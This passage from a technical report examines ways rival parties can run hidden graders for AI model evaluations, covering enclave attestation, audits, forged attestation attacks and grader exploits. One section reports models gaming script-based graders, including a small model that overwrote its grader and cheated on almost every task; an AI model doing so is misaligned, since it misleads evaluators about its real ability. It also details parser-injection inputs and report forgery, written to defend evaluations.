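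To build a secret grader with Kettle, the evaluator first sends a random number to the machine's operator, who has to include it when launching the enclave. The enclave creates an encryption key and returns an attestation report that covers both the key and the number. If the report is valid and the measurement matches the expected value, the evaluator knows the enclave is running a genuine copy of Kettle, newly started for its request. The evaluator then sends the source code over a connection that only the enclave can decrypt. After the build, a second report covers a record of the source, the packages and tools used, and the resulting binary.

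The owner therefore learns the hashes and also which packages the grader uses, which might reveal something about the test. Arko and Asad arrange the input hashes in a tree so a builder can prove it used one package without naming the others. But anyone who checks the signed hash needs the whole record, which in the published format lists every package. An evaluator could hide the packages only if the format changed.

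Two other weaknesses matter more when the author of the code is the suspect. Current releases of Kettle have no inner sandbox, so a malicious build script runs in the same virtual machine as the program that records its output. Kettle also identifies source code by its Git hashes, which use SHA-1, an old hash function with known collisions. An evaluator might prepare fair and unfair versions of a file that have the same hash. Arko and Asad argue that recording two Git hashes, one for the commit and one for the file tree, reduces this risk. However, Git computes both from the hashes of the individual files, so swapping one version for the other would leave both unchanged. They suggest hashing every file with a newer function as a future improvement, which would solve this.

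Even a perfect attestable build shows only that a binary with a particular hash came from source code with a particular hash. An owner who has seen neither the binary nor the source can't tell from this whether the grader is fair or leaks information. The link between the hashes becomes useful if someone the owner trusts has read the source. The hash can also show that the evaluator used the same grader on a competitor's model, or chose the grader before seeing any outputs.

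A Python script needs no compiler, so the run record already contains the hash of its source. Attestable builds are mainly useful for compiled graders, such as the circuit simulator.

### Certifying a property of secret code

An owner cares more about what a grader does than about its hash. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running agreed checks on the grader's secret source code inside an enclave and publishing only the results. This is a form of property-based attestation, an idea from the early 2000s in which a computer proves that its software has some property instead of proving exactly which software it runs.

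The evaluator sends its code to an enclave that runs a public checking program. The enclave hashes the code, runs the checks and signs the results. A separate attestable build links the same code to a binary, so the owner receives two signed statements:

```
build:  source hash, build-settings hash, binary measurement
audit:  source hash, build-settings hash, hash of any private extra input,
        audit settings, results
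```

The owner checks that the two statements contain the same source and build-settings hashes, and that the binary measurement matches the running grader. If both checks pass, the audit results apply to that grader. For a script that isn't compiled, the audit statement and the script's hash are enough. The owner learns the hashes, the audit settings and the results, and has to trust the enclave's manufacturer and the checking tools.

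If the hidden grader is a public library with one secret setting, the owner could guess the setting from the hash, as with a short answer key. A comment of random characters in the source code would serve as a salt.

Imamura's prototype is much narrower than the proposal. It checks the syntax of a Python script and scans it with Bandit, a security tool, inside an SGX enclave. The prototype produces a valid signed report, but Imamura didn't test the complete chain from source code to running program. A security scan may find suspicious operations, but it won't detect that a grader rejects correct answers.

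The parties could get better evidence of fairness if the audit tested the grader's verdicts. Imamura gives a similar example in which an enclave certifies a secret model's benchmark score. The evaluator would commit to the grader's hash before seeing the test cases, so that it couldn't write a grader that recognised them. The owner would then supply 300 non-secret outputs with the verdicts it expects. It should write some of these in its own model's style, to check whether the hidden code grades that style more strictly.

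Like tests of a model judge, these tests would probably miss a secret trigger such as "zq7". Running more tests helps the owner but gradually reveals the hidden rules. The parties could reveal less by publishing only the number of unexpected verdicts, though the owner then couldn't see which cases caused them.

Imamura also suggests using an AI system to audit the code. For a grader of a few hundred lines, this may be the most useful check, since a strong language model could look for special cases that tests would miss. The parties would agree beforehand on the questions to ask the model and have the enclave publish only short answers. They would have to remove comments and check for other text in the code that might influence the model. Both would also have to trust a model whose judgement neither can fully verify.

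A formal proof of fairness would need an exact definition of a correct answer, as it would for a model judge. A proof is more useful for establishing a narrower property, such as that no secret input can reach the network.

An evaluator can also run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, as Imamura acknowledges. Before the audit, the owner should therefore insist on particular checks rather than accept whatever certificate the evaluator offers. Imamura also advises using a machine run by a neutral third party, because someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to forge reports.

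### Proving the compilation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, it could link a binary to secret source code without anyone having to trust a chip manufacturer. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, apply the underlying technology to compilers. The two sides first agree on a compiler and its hash. The builder then runs the compiler in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which records every step and proves that the steps followed the rules. This produces a receipt containing the proof, the source hash and the compiled code. Anyone can check the receipt without special hardware, but they have to trust the proof system and its implementation.

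They tested the method on 200 randomly generated C programs and 52 files from two cryptographic libraries. All 252 compiled successfully, and the checks detected every attempt to change the source, compiler or output in their attack tests. The costs for the random programs were high:

| | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary compilation | 0.009 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| Compilation with a proof | 79 seconds | 979 seconds |
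| Checking the proof | 50 seconds | 69 seconds |
| Size of the receipt | 2.8 MB | 114 MB |

Producing the proof typically took more than 8,000 times as long as ordinary compilation. Ron and Monperrus emphasize that a builder has to do this only once. But checking the proof also took thousands of times as long as recompiling the program. For programs this small, anyone who has the source code and the compiler would do better to rebuild the program than to check the proof.

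The proof would make more sense for someone who doesn't have the source, but in the published design the person checking it has both the source and the compiled code, and Ron and Monperrus say that they don't need the zero-knowledge property. To hide a grader, an evaluator would have to turn on that property and replace the compiled code in the receipt with its hash. The owner would then have the same link between two hashes that an attestable build provides.

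The prototype also uses a small teaching compiler that handles only part of C and compiles one file at a time. Even a faster prototype would help the two parties little, because they already rely on a chip manufacturer for the grading itself. This kind of proof can't easily replace the enclave for grading, since whoever produces the proof normally needs both secret files.

### Hiding some lines and restricting what they can do

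Allow-listed redaction addresses the worry that hidden code will leak data. Trask and colleagues observe that even secret programs consist of ordinary operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices, that aren't secret themselves. An author can therefore hide part of the code if a tool guarantees that the hidden part uses only operations from an agreed list. If nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave, the hidden part can't either.

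In their system, the evaluator marks the lines to hide and uploads the code to PySyft. A tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines against the list. Before deciding whether to approve the code, the owner receives the visible part with a statement that the rest passed this check. The owner has to trust the enclave, PySyft, the checking tool and the list. A grader might look like this to the owner:

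```
x = read_number(output)
[hidden: uses only add, multiply and compare]
return verdict
```

The hidden line could multiply x by 1.02 before comparing it with the reference answer. With a 1% tolerance, the grader would then reject exactly correct answers, even though multiplication is on the list and no data leaves the enclave.

Hidden code can also leak information through the score. For 500 questions, the three totals in the run record have 125,751 possible combinations, enough to encode the owner's answers to eight four-option questions. The leak is small and might produce strange-looking totals, but it grows with every run, which is another reason for the enclave to stop after one.

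The restrictions also depend on the software that enforces them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026) describes a vulnerability in PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier, which ran approved code without proper isolation or checks for dangerous operations, so someone whose code had been approved could take over the whole server. The double-blind evaluation of Gemini used a later version, 0.10, but the flaw shows why approval alone isn't enough. Python is difficult to restrict because a program can choose which function to call while running.

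That evaluation tested redaction only in part, because some of Google's code went uninspected, and AVERI graded the responses by hand rather than with a hidden grader. A grader that mostly compares numbers and short texts should need a much shorter list of operations than Gemini does, so redaction may work better for graders than it did for Gemini.

### Choosing a method

Two rivals should start with a public grader and a secret answer key, because this is the only option that lets both read all the grading rules without involving anyone else. If a small part of the grader must stay hidden, the public code can run that part in a sandbox without network access and accept only "correct", "incorrect" or "no verdict" from it for each answer. Redaction can add a further restriction. These measures deal with most of the risk of leaks, and the rivals can set them up themselves.

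Fairness is harder to establish without a third party. If the possible bias is limited, the owner may accept a hidden grader that passes tests the owner chose after the evaluator committed to the code. When more depends on the score, the parties must agree on someone to read the code in confidence. That person should be easier to find than an intermediary who holds all the data, because a code reader sees neither the outputs nor the answers.

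*Attestable builds* suggests using the reader's judgement by letting auditors sign public log entries that vouch for a particular version of the source code. The attestable build then links that version to the binary, and the attestation report links the binary to the grading run. The reader should compute the source hash directly from the files, with a modern hash function such as SHA-256, because a hash supplied by the evaluator could belong to a different version.

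## What can go wrong when the hash matches?

A matching hash is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signed it, and researchers have forged signed reports for both Intel and AMD processors. Even if the report is genuine, an output can exploit a bug in the agreed grader, or a party can publish only the best of several runs.

### Forged reports

In September 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on Intel SGX. It requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says the attack takes under 45 minutes. The attacker obtains a key that can sign attestation reports. The researchers warned that anyone with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while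 reading the data (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

A month later, an overlapping team announced a similar attack on newer servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) again spent under $1,000 on equipment that earlier work had estimated would cost about $170,000. They extracted a key from an Intel machine that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date, and could then sign SGX or TDX reports for programs running unprotected. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from a different computer. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they stole secret keys from a program inside the enclave, which exposes data but doesn't by itself let an attacker forge a report.

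Physical attacks have since become more practical. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, describe a small, cheap device that someone can install in minutes. It can forge TDX reports without slowing the server's memory, a side effect that made earlier attacks easier to notice.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the flaws behind TEE.fail in existing chips. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't correct the memory encryption with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out mitigations because such attacks are out of scope. AMD has made an exception for at least one other physical attack, which it fixed in December 2025 as an extra precaution, according to its *SEV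 Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

These attacks matter most when one of the two parties controls the machine. Suppose the model owner operates the server in the test with 500 outputs. It forges a report that contains the agreed measurement and the hash of its own public key. The report passes all the evaluator's checks, so the evaluator encrypts the answer key with that public key, and the owner can decrypt it. The owner can then sign a run record with any score without running the grader.

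The false score is easier to fix than the leak of the answer key to the owner, which can't be undone. The owner had to commit to its outputs before it saw the key, so if it reports 450 correct answers, a neutral person with the outputs and the key can regrade them and get 257.

The obvious precaution is to use a machine that neither party can touch, such as one in a large cloud company's well-guarded data centre. But a report may not show that the machine is there. According to the Ritual engineer, an ordinary TDX report from Google's cloud has no Google signature confirming the machine's location, and someone could boot the same published firmware in a basement and get a report that looks the same.

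*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for the unique identifier of the machine's chip. A party then compares this identifier with the one in the attestation report or the manufacturer's certificates. A key stolen from another machine doesn't help a forger, because it belongs to a different chip. The check takes about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar system for its own chips. For a single test, the parties could ask a neutral data centre for the identifier and write it into their agreement.

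A matching hash does not help if someone tampers with the machine inside the data centre. Someone could also have stolen the machine's keys before it arrived, so Sakurai suggests that the organisation reset them when it installs the machine.

Checking the identifier may also help when a client verifies a genuine report from one machine while its data goes to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on this problem in attested TLS, a protocol for encrypted connections to enclaves. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the problem.

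Some attacks use only software and need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows how to forge SEV-SNP reports this way. *Mior* (XCA, 2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can read and change an enclave's memory or forge its reports. In one respect, these attacks are more serious than the physical ones, because SEV-SNP is supposed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) also covers Skyfall, which exposes data.

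Shen and Qin (2026) report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that firmware updates can fix many software attacks and that AMD has issued them for Fabricked. But they also developed an attack that defeats the check that the firmware is recent. On Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP, they extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. An attacker can use it to forge reports for any firmware version, including ones with all the fixes. AMD replied that no action was needed because the attack depends on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. The parties should refuse to use Milan chips, which they can recognise from AMD's certificates.

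*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that known flaws in TDX and SEV-SNP shouldn't stop people from using enclaves to protect academic integrity. This argument is reasonable for a researcher who rents a cloud machine and has little to gain from breaking into it, but weaker for a company that runs its own servers and whose product launch depends on the score.

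### Weaker signatures

A forger who could break the signature scheme wouldn't need access to any machine. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but wrote that the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public.

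The effect on attestation is therefore unknown. AMD signs its reports with ECDSA, a widely used elliptic-curve scheme, and Intel and AWS use elliptic-curve signatures too. If the weaknesses extend to these schemes, an attacker might eventually be able to forge reports from anywhere.

The grader's hash and the commitments to the two files are probably still reliable. The companies wrote that their findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. One of those standards is a signature scheme that relies entirely on hash functions, so a serious weakness in the usual hash functions would have affected it.

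Attestation can't switch to post-quantum signatures until manufacturers change the signing hardware and firmware. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists eight companies that support a faster switch, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA aren't among them, and neither December statement gives a date for attestation signatures.

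The two parties can take precautions themselves. The enclave's software creates the key that protects their files, so they can choose software that uses post-quantum encryption. Otherwise, someone could record the encrypted answer key now and decrypt it in a few years. They can also post the attestation report to a public log immediately. If the signature scheme is broken in 2028, a log entry from 2026 will still show that the report existed before anyone was known to be able to forge one.

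New signature schemes can also fail. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Manufacturers could reduce this risk by signing each report with both an old and a new scheme, so a forger would have to break both.

### Outputs that attack the grader

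Both parties may read the grader and still miss a bug, such as the tolerance that accepts 10,001 for 10,000. The fraction grammar suggested earlier allows the answer "3/0". A grader that converts it to a fraction without checking for zero will crash, and one bad output could stop the whole run.

The owner doesn't have to look for such bugs deliberately, because models learn to exploit graders during training. Gupta and Joshi report that 13 leading models exploited script-based graders for tool-using agents at rates between 0% and 22.3%. In another experiment they cite, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite its own grader, and it ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the tasks. A model trained against a similar grader might therefore produce exploits that nobody at the owner's company knows about.

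The grader should treat every output as if an attacker had written it, especially when it uses SymPy. SymPy's `parse_expr` function passes text to Python's `eval`, which runs it as code, so an output could contain a program that reads the answer key or marks every later answer correct. Even a harmless-looking expression like `9**9**9` may make the grader run out of time or memory if it tries to compute the result, which has about 370 million digits.

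Splitting the grader into two processes limits the damage a malicious output can do. The first process reads a single output and converts it to a standard form, such as `-3/4`. It runs in a sandbox without access to the answer key, other outputs, the network or the attestation hardware. The second process checks that the result is in that form and compares it with the reference. An output that takes over the first process can change only its own answer, which the owner could have done anyway by submitting a different output. The sandbox also needs limits on memory and computing steps, and each output needs a new process.

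The answer key needs the same treatment, since an evaluator could write an entry that exploits the parser to copy the owner's outputs.

This separation works best when the second process is simple. If it has to check whether two formulas are equal, it needs SymPy and both formulas at once, so a bug in SymPy could still expose the reference answer. For integers, it only has to compare two short strings.

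Even a simple parser can accept more than its programmer intended. Python's `int` function reads "1_000" as 1000 and accepts digits from other writing systems, such as Arabic. A regular expression that ends in `$` also allows a line break after the answer. A safer parser lists the permitted characters, sets a maximum length and rejects everything else before converting the text to a number.

If the parties find a bug after the test, they can fix it and regrade the same committed files. They should publish both grader hashes and both scores so readers can see how much the fix changed the result. They should also agree beforehand on who decides whether something is a bug, because the party that gains from a correction will usually be the one to propose it.

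### Showing only the best run

A valid report proves that a run happened but doesn't rule out other runs. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly. It would score 250 on average, but the best of 20 independent sets of outputs would average about 271, four percentage points higher. Real models would gain less because they consistently get many questions right or wrong.

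Neither party can secretly repeat a run in a working enclave, because each run creates a new encryption key and both parties must send their files again. But the operator could see a bad score first, block the report and claim that the machine crashed. If the operator is the model owner, it could then ask for another run with new outputs.

The evaluator should agree to a second run only on outputs the owner has already committed to. A deterministic grader will then give the same score, so the owner gains nothing from the second run. But if the grader is a model judge whose verdicts vary, a second run would still give the owner another chance at a higher score.

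The nonces in the run record already stop the owner from substituting a report from an earlier run.

The parties could also number the runs, but the enclave can't reliably keep count by itself. It loses its memory when it stops, and the operator can replace a counter saved on disk with an older copy. The counter therefore has to be somewhere the operator can't reset it, such as on the evaluator's server.

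Nonces and private counters don't protect outsiders if both parties prefer a high score. For instance, an evaluator who wants to keep a paying client may agree to discard the first four runs. A public log makes this harder. Before grading, the enclave posts the owner's name, the grader's hash and both commitments. It grades only after receiving a signed receipt from the log, and posts the score when it finishes. Anyone can then see that one published score followed five announced runs. An announcement without a score may be due to a real crash, but the parties have to explain it.

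The log has to be append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. It records only runs that use the agreed enclave software. An owner can still practise privately on similar questions, or hire several evaluators and publicise only the best result. A regulator can reduce this selective reporting by accepting only logged scores and requiring owners to list all their tests.

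### Grading twice on independent hardware

If the grader is deterministic, the parties can check a suspicious report by rerunning the grader, perhaps on both an Intel machine in one company's cloud and an AMD machine in another's. The launch measurements will differ, but the hashes of the grader, settings, answer key and outputs should match. The hash of the verdict list should match too, provided that both runs use the same salts and the parties have removed numerical differences between the machines. If one of the 500 verdicts differs, the verdict-list hashes won't match.

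A forger who controls one machine can report any score, but a false score won't match the one from a second, uncompromised machine. The mismatch doesn't show which machine is wrong, so the parties need a third machine or an arbiter.

A mismatch between two model judges is harder to interpret, because it could come from a forgery or just from rounding differences between GPUs.

As with repeating a test on several platforms, each extra machine makes the score harder to fake but the data easier to steal. Suppose each machine has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others:

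| Machines | All compromised, so a false score can go unnoticed | At least one compromised, so the data can leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

Running the grader on machines from two manufacturers and comparing the results helps less than it would if the risks were fully independent. The TEE.fail attack affected both Intel and AMD, so using both adds little protection against someone with physical access to both machines. The machines should therefore have different operators too. Even then, the comparison can't reveal a bug in the grader, because both machines run the same code.

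Both machines should be somewhere that neither party controls. If each party operated one, the score would be protected, since neither could forge the other's report. But each would have the other's secret file on a server in its own building, along with the time and tools to extract it.

Governments can also be a threat. The Ritual engineer notes that the US issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters can demand customer records and forbid a company from telling the customer. Using machines in two countries makes it harder for one government to change a score, but it gives a second government a chance to obtain the data.

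Regrading only when someone disputes the score avoids much of this burden. An arbiter sees everything, but only in a dispute, and can regrade the files on an ordinary computer without relying on a chip manufacturer.

An arbiter can also check a random sample. This requires a separate commitment, with its own salt, for each answer, output and verdict. After the score is published, the parties choose 50 questions at random and reveal only those to the arbiter. If someone falsified 25 of the 500 verdicts, enough to change the score by five percentage points, the sample has a 93% chance of including at least one of them.

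Another option is secure multiparty computation, in which several computers work on encrypted or divided data that none of them can read. The Ritual engineer warns that this is slow and requires a lot of communication. Grading 500 multiple-choice letters should take little time and communication, and the parties might not need an enclave. The method is far less practical for a grader that uses SymPy, and even less so for a large model judge.

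### A grader on a computer both sides can inspect

A grader that compares short answers needs so little computing that it could run on hardware simple enough for people to inspect. Arms control researchers have considered this idea for a similar problem, in which an inspector wants to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine but the country that owns it can't reveal the design. A device called an information barrier measures the warhead's radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail". The owner must be sure it doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure it has no hidden switch. Glaser warned in an interview with Princeton Engineering (2019) that whoever builds the machine and controls the inspection can make it "always" show a green light.

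Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, wrote that thirty years of research had produced no information barrier that satisfied both sides. They built a prototype from an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern chip. Enthusiasts have photographed the processor and reconstructed its whole circuit. The processor's designers also couldn't have planned a back door for a use nobody had thought of yet.

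The prototype sorts a radiation measurement into 12 energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a reference object. If M_i is the measured count in range i and T_i is the reference count, it computes

χ² = Σ (M_i − T_i)² / T_i

and accepts the object if the result is below an agreed limit. The software takes up about 4,000 bytes. In 150 measurements each of a matching and a slightly different radioactive source, the scores of the two groups were clearly separate. Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources, not warheads.

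Grading multiple-choice answers is easier. A 6502 could compare 500 pairs of letters and count the matches in about a hundredth of a second. The machine could also check both files against their published commitments, since a small hash program would fit in its memory. It could grade short integer answers too, but SymPy and model judges are far too large for it.

The two parties would have to meet in person, because an Apple IIe can't produce an attestation report or protect its memory from someone in the room. They could buy ten used machines, choose one at random for the test and let each side take some of the others apart. They would load their files from disks, watch the machine display three totals, and then destroy the disks and memory chips. An outsider would have to rely on the parties' signed statement, which is good evidence if they are rivals but weak evidence if they are friends.

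They would also have to check the room and the machine for anything hidden, such as a transmitter that sends out the contents of the machine's memory. Kütt and Glaser hadn't yet developed a way to confirm that a particular 6502 processor matched the original design, but suggested X-ray microscopy. They were also considering storing the software on punched cards instead of memory chips, so that people could see the program directly.

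Some researchers hope to combine this kind of inspection with remote attestation. The Trustless TEE Initiative plans open chip designs and ways to examine finished chips without destroying them, but the Ritual engineer who describes it expects the hardware to take years. Until then, a vintage computer is an option only for tests important enough to justify the travel and simple enough to fit in a few thousand bytes.
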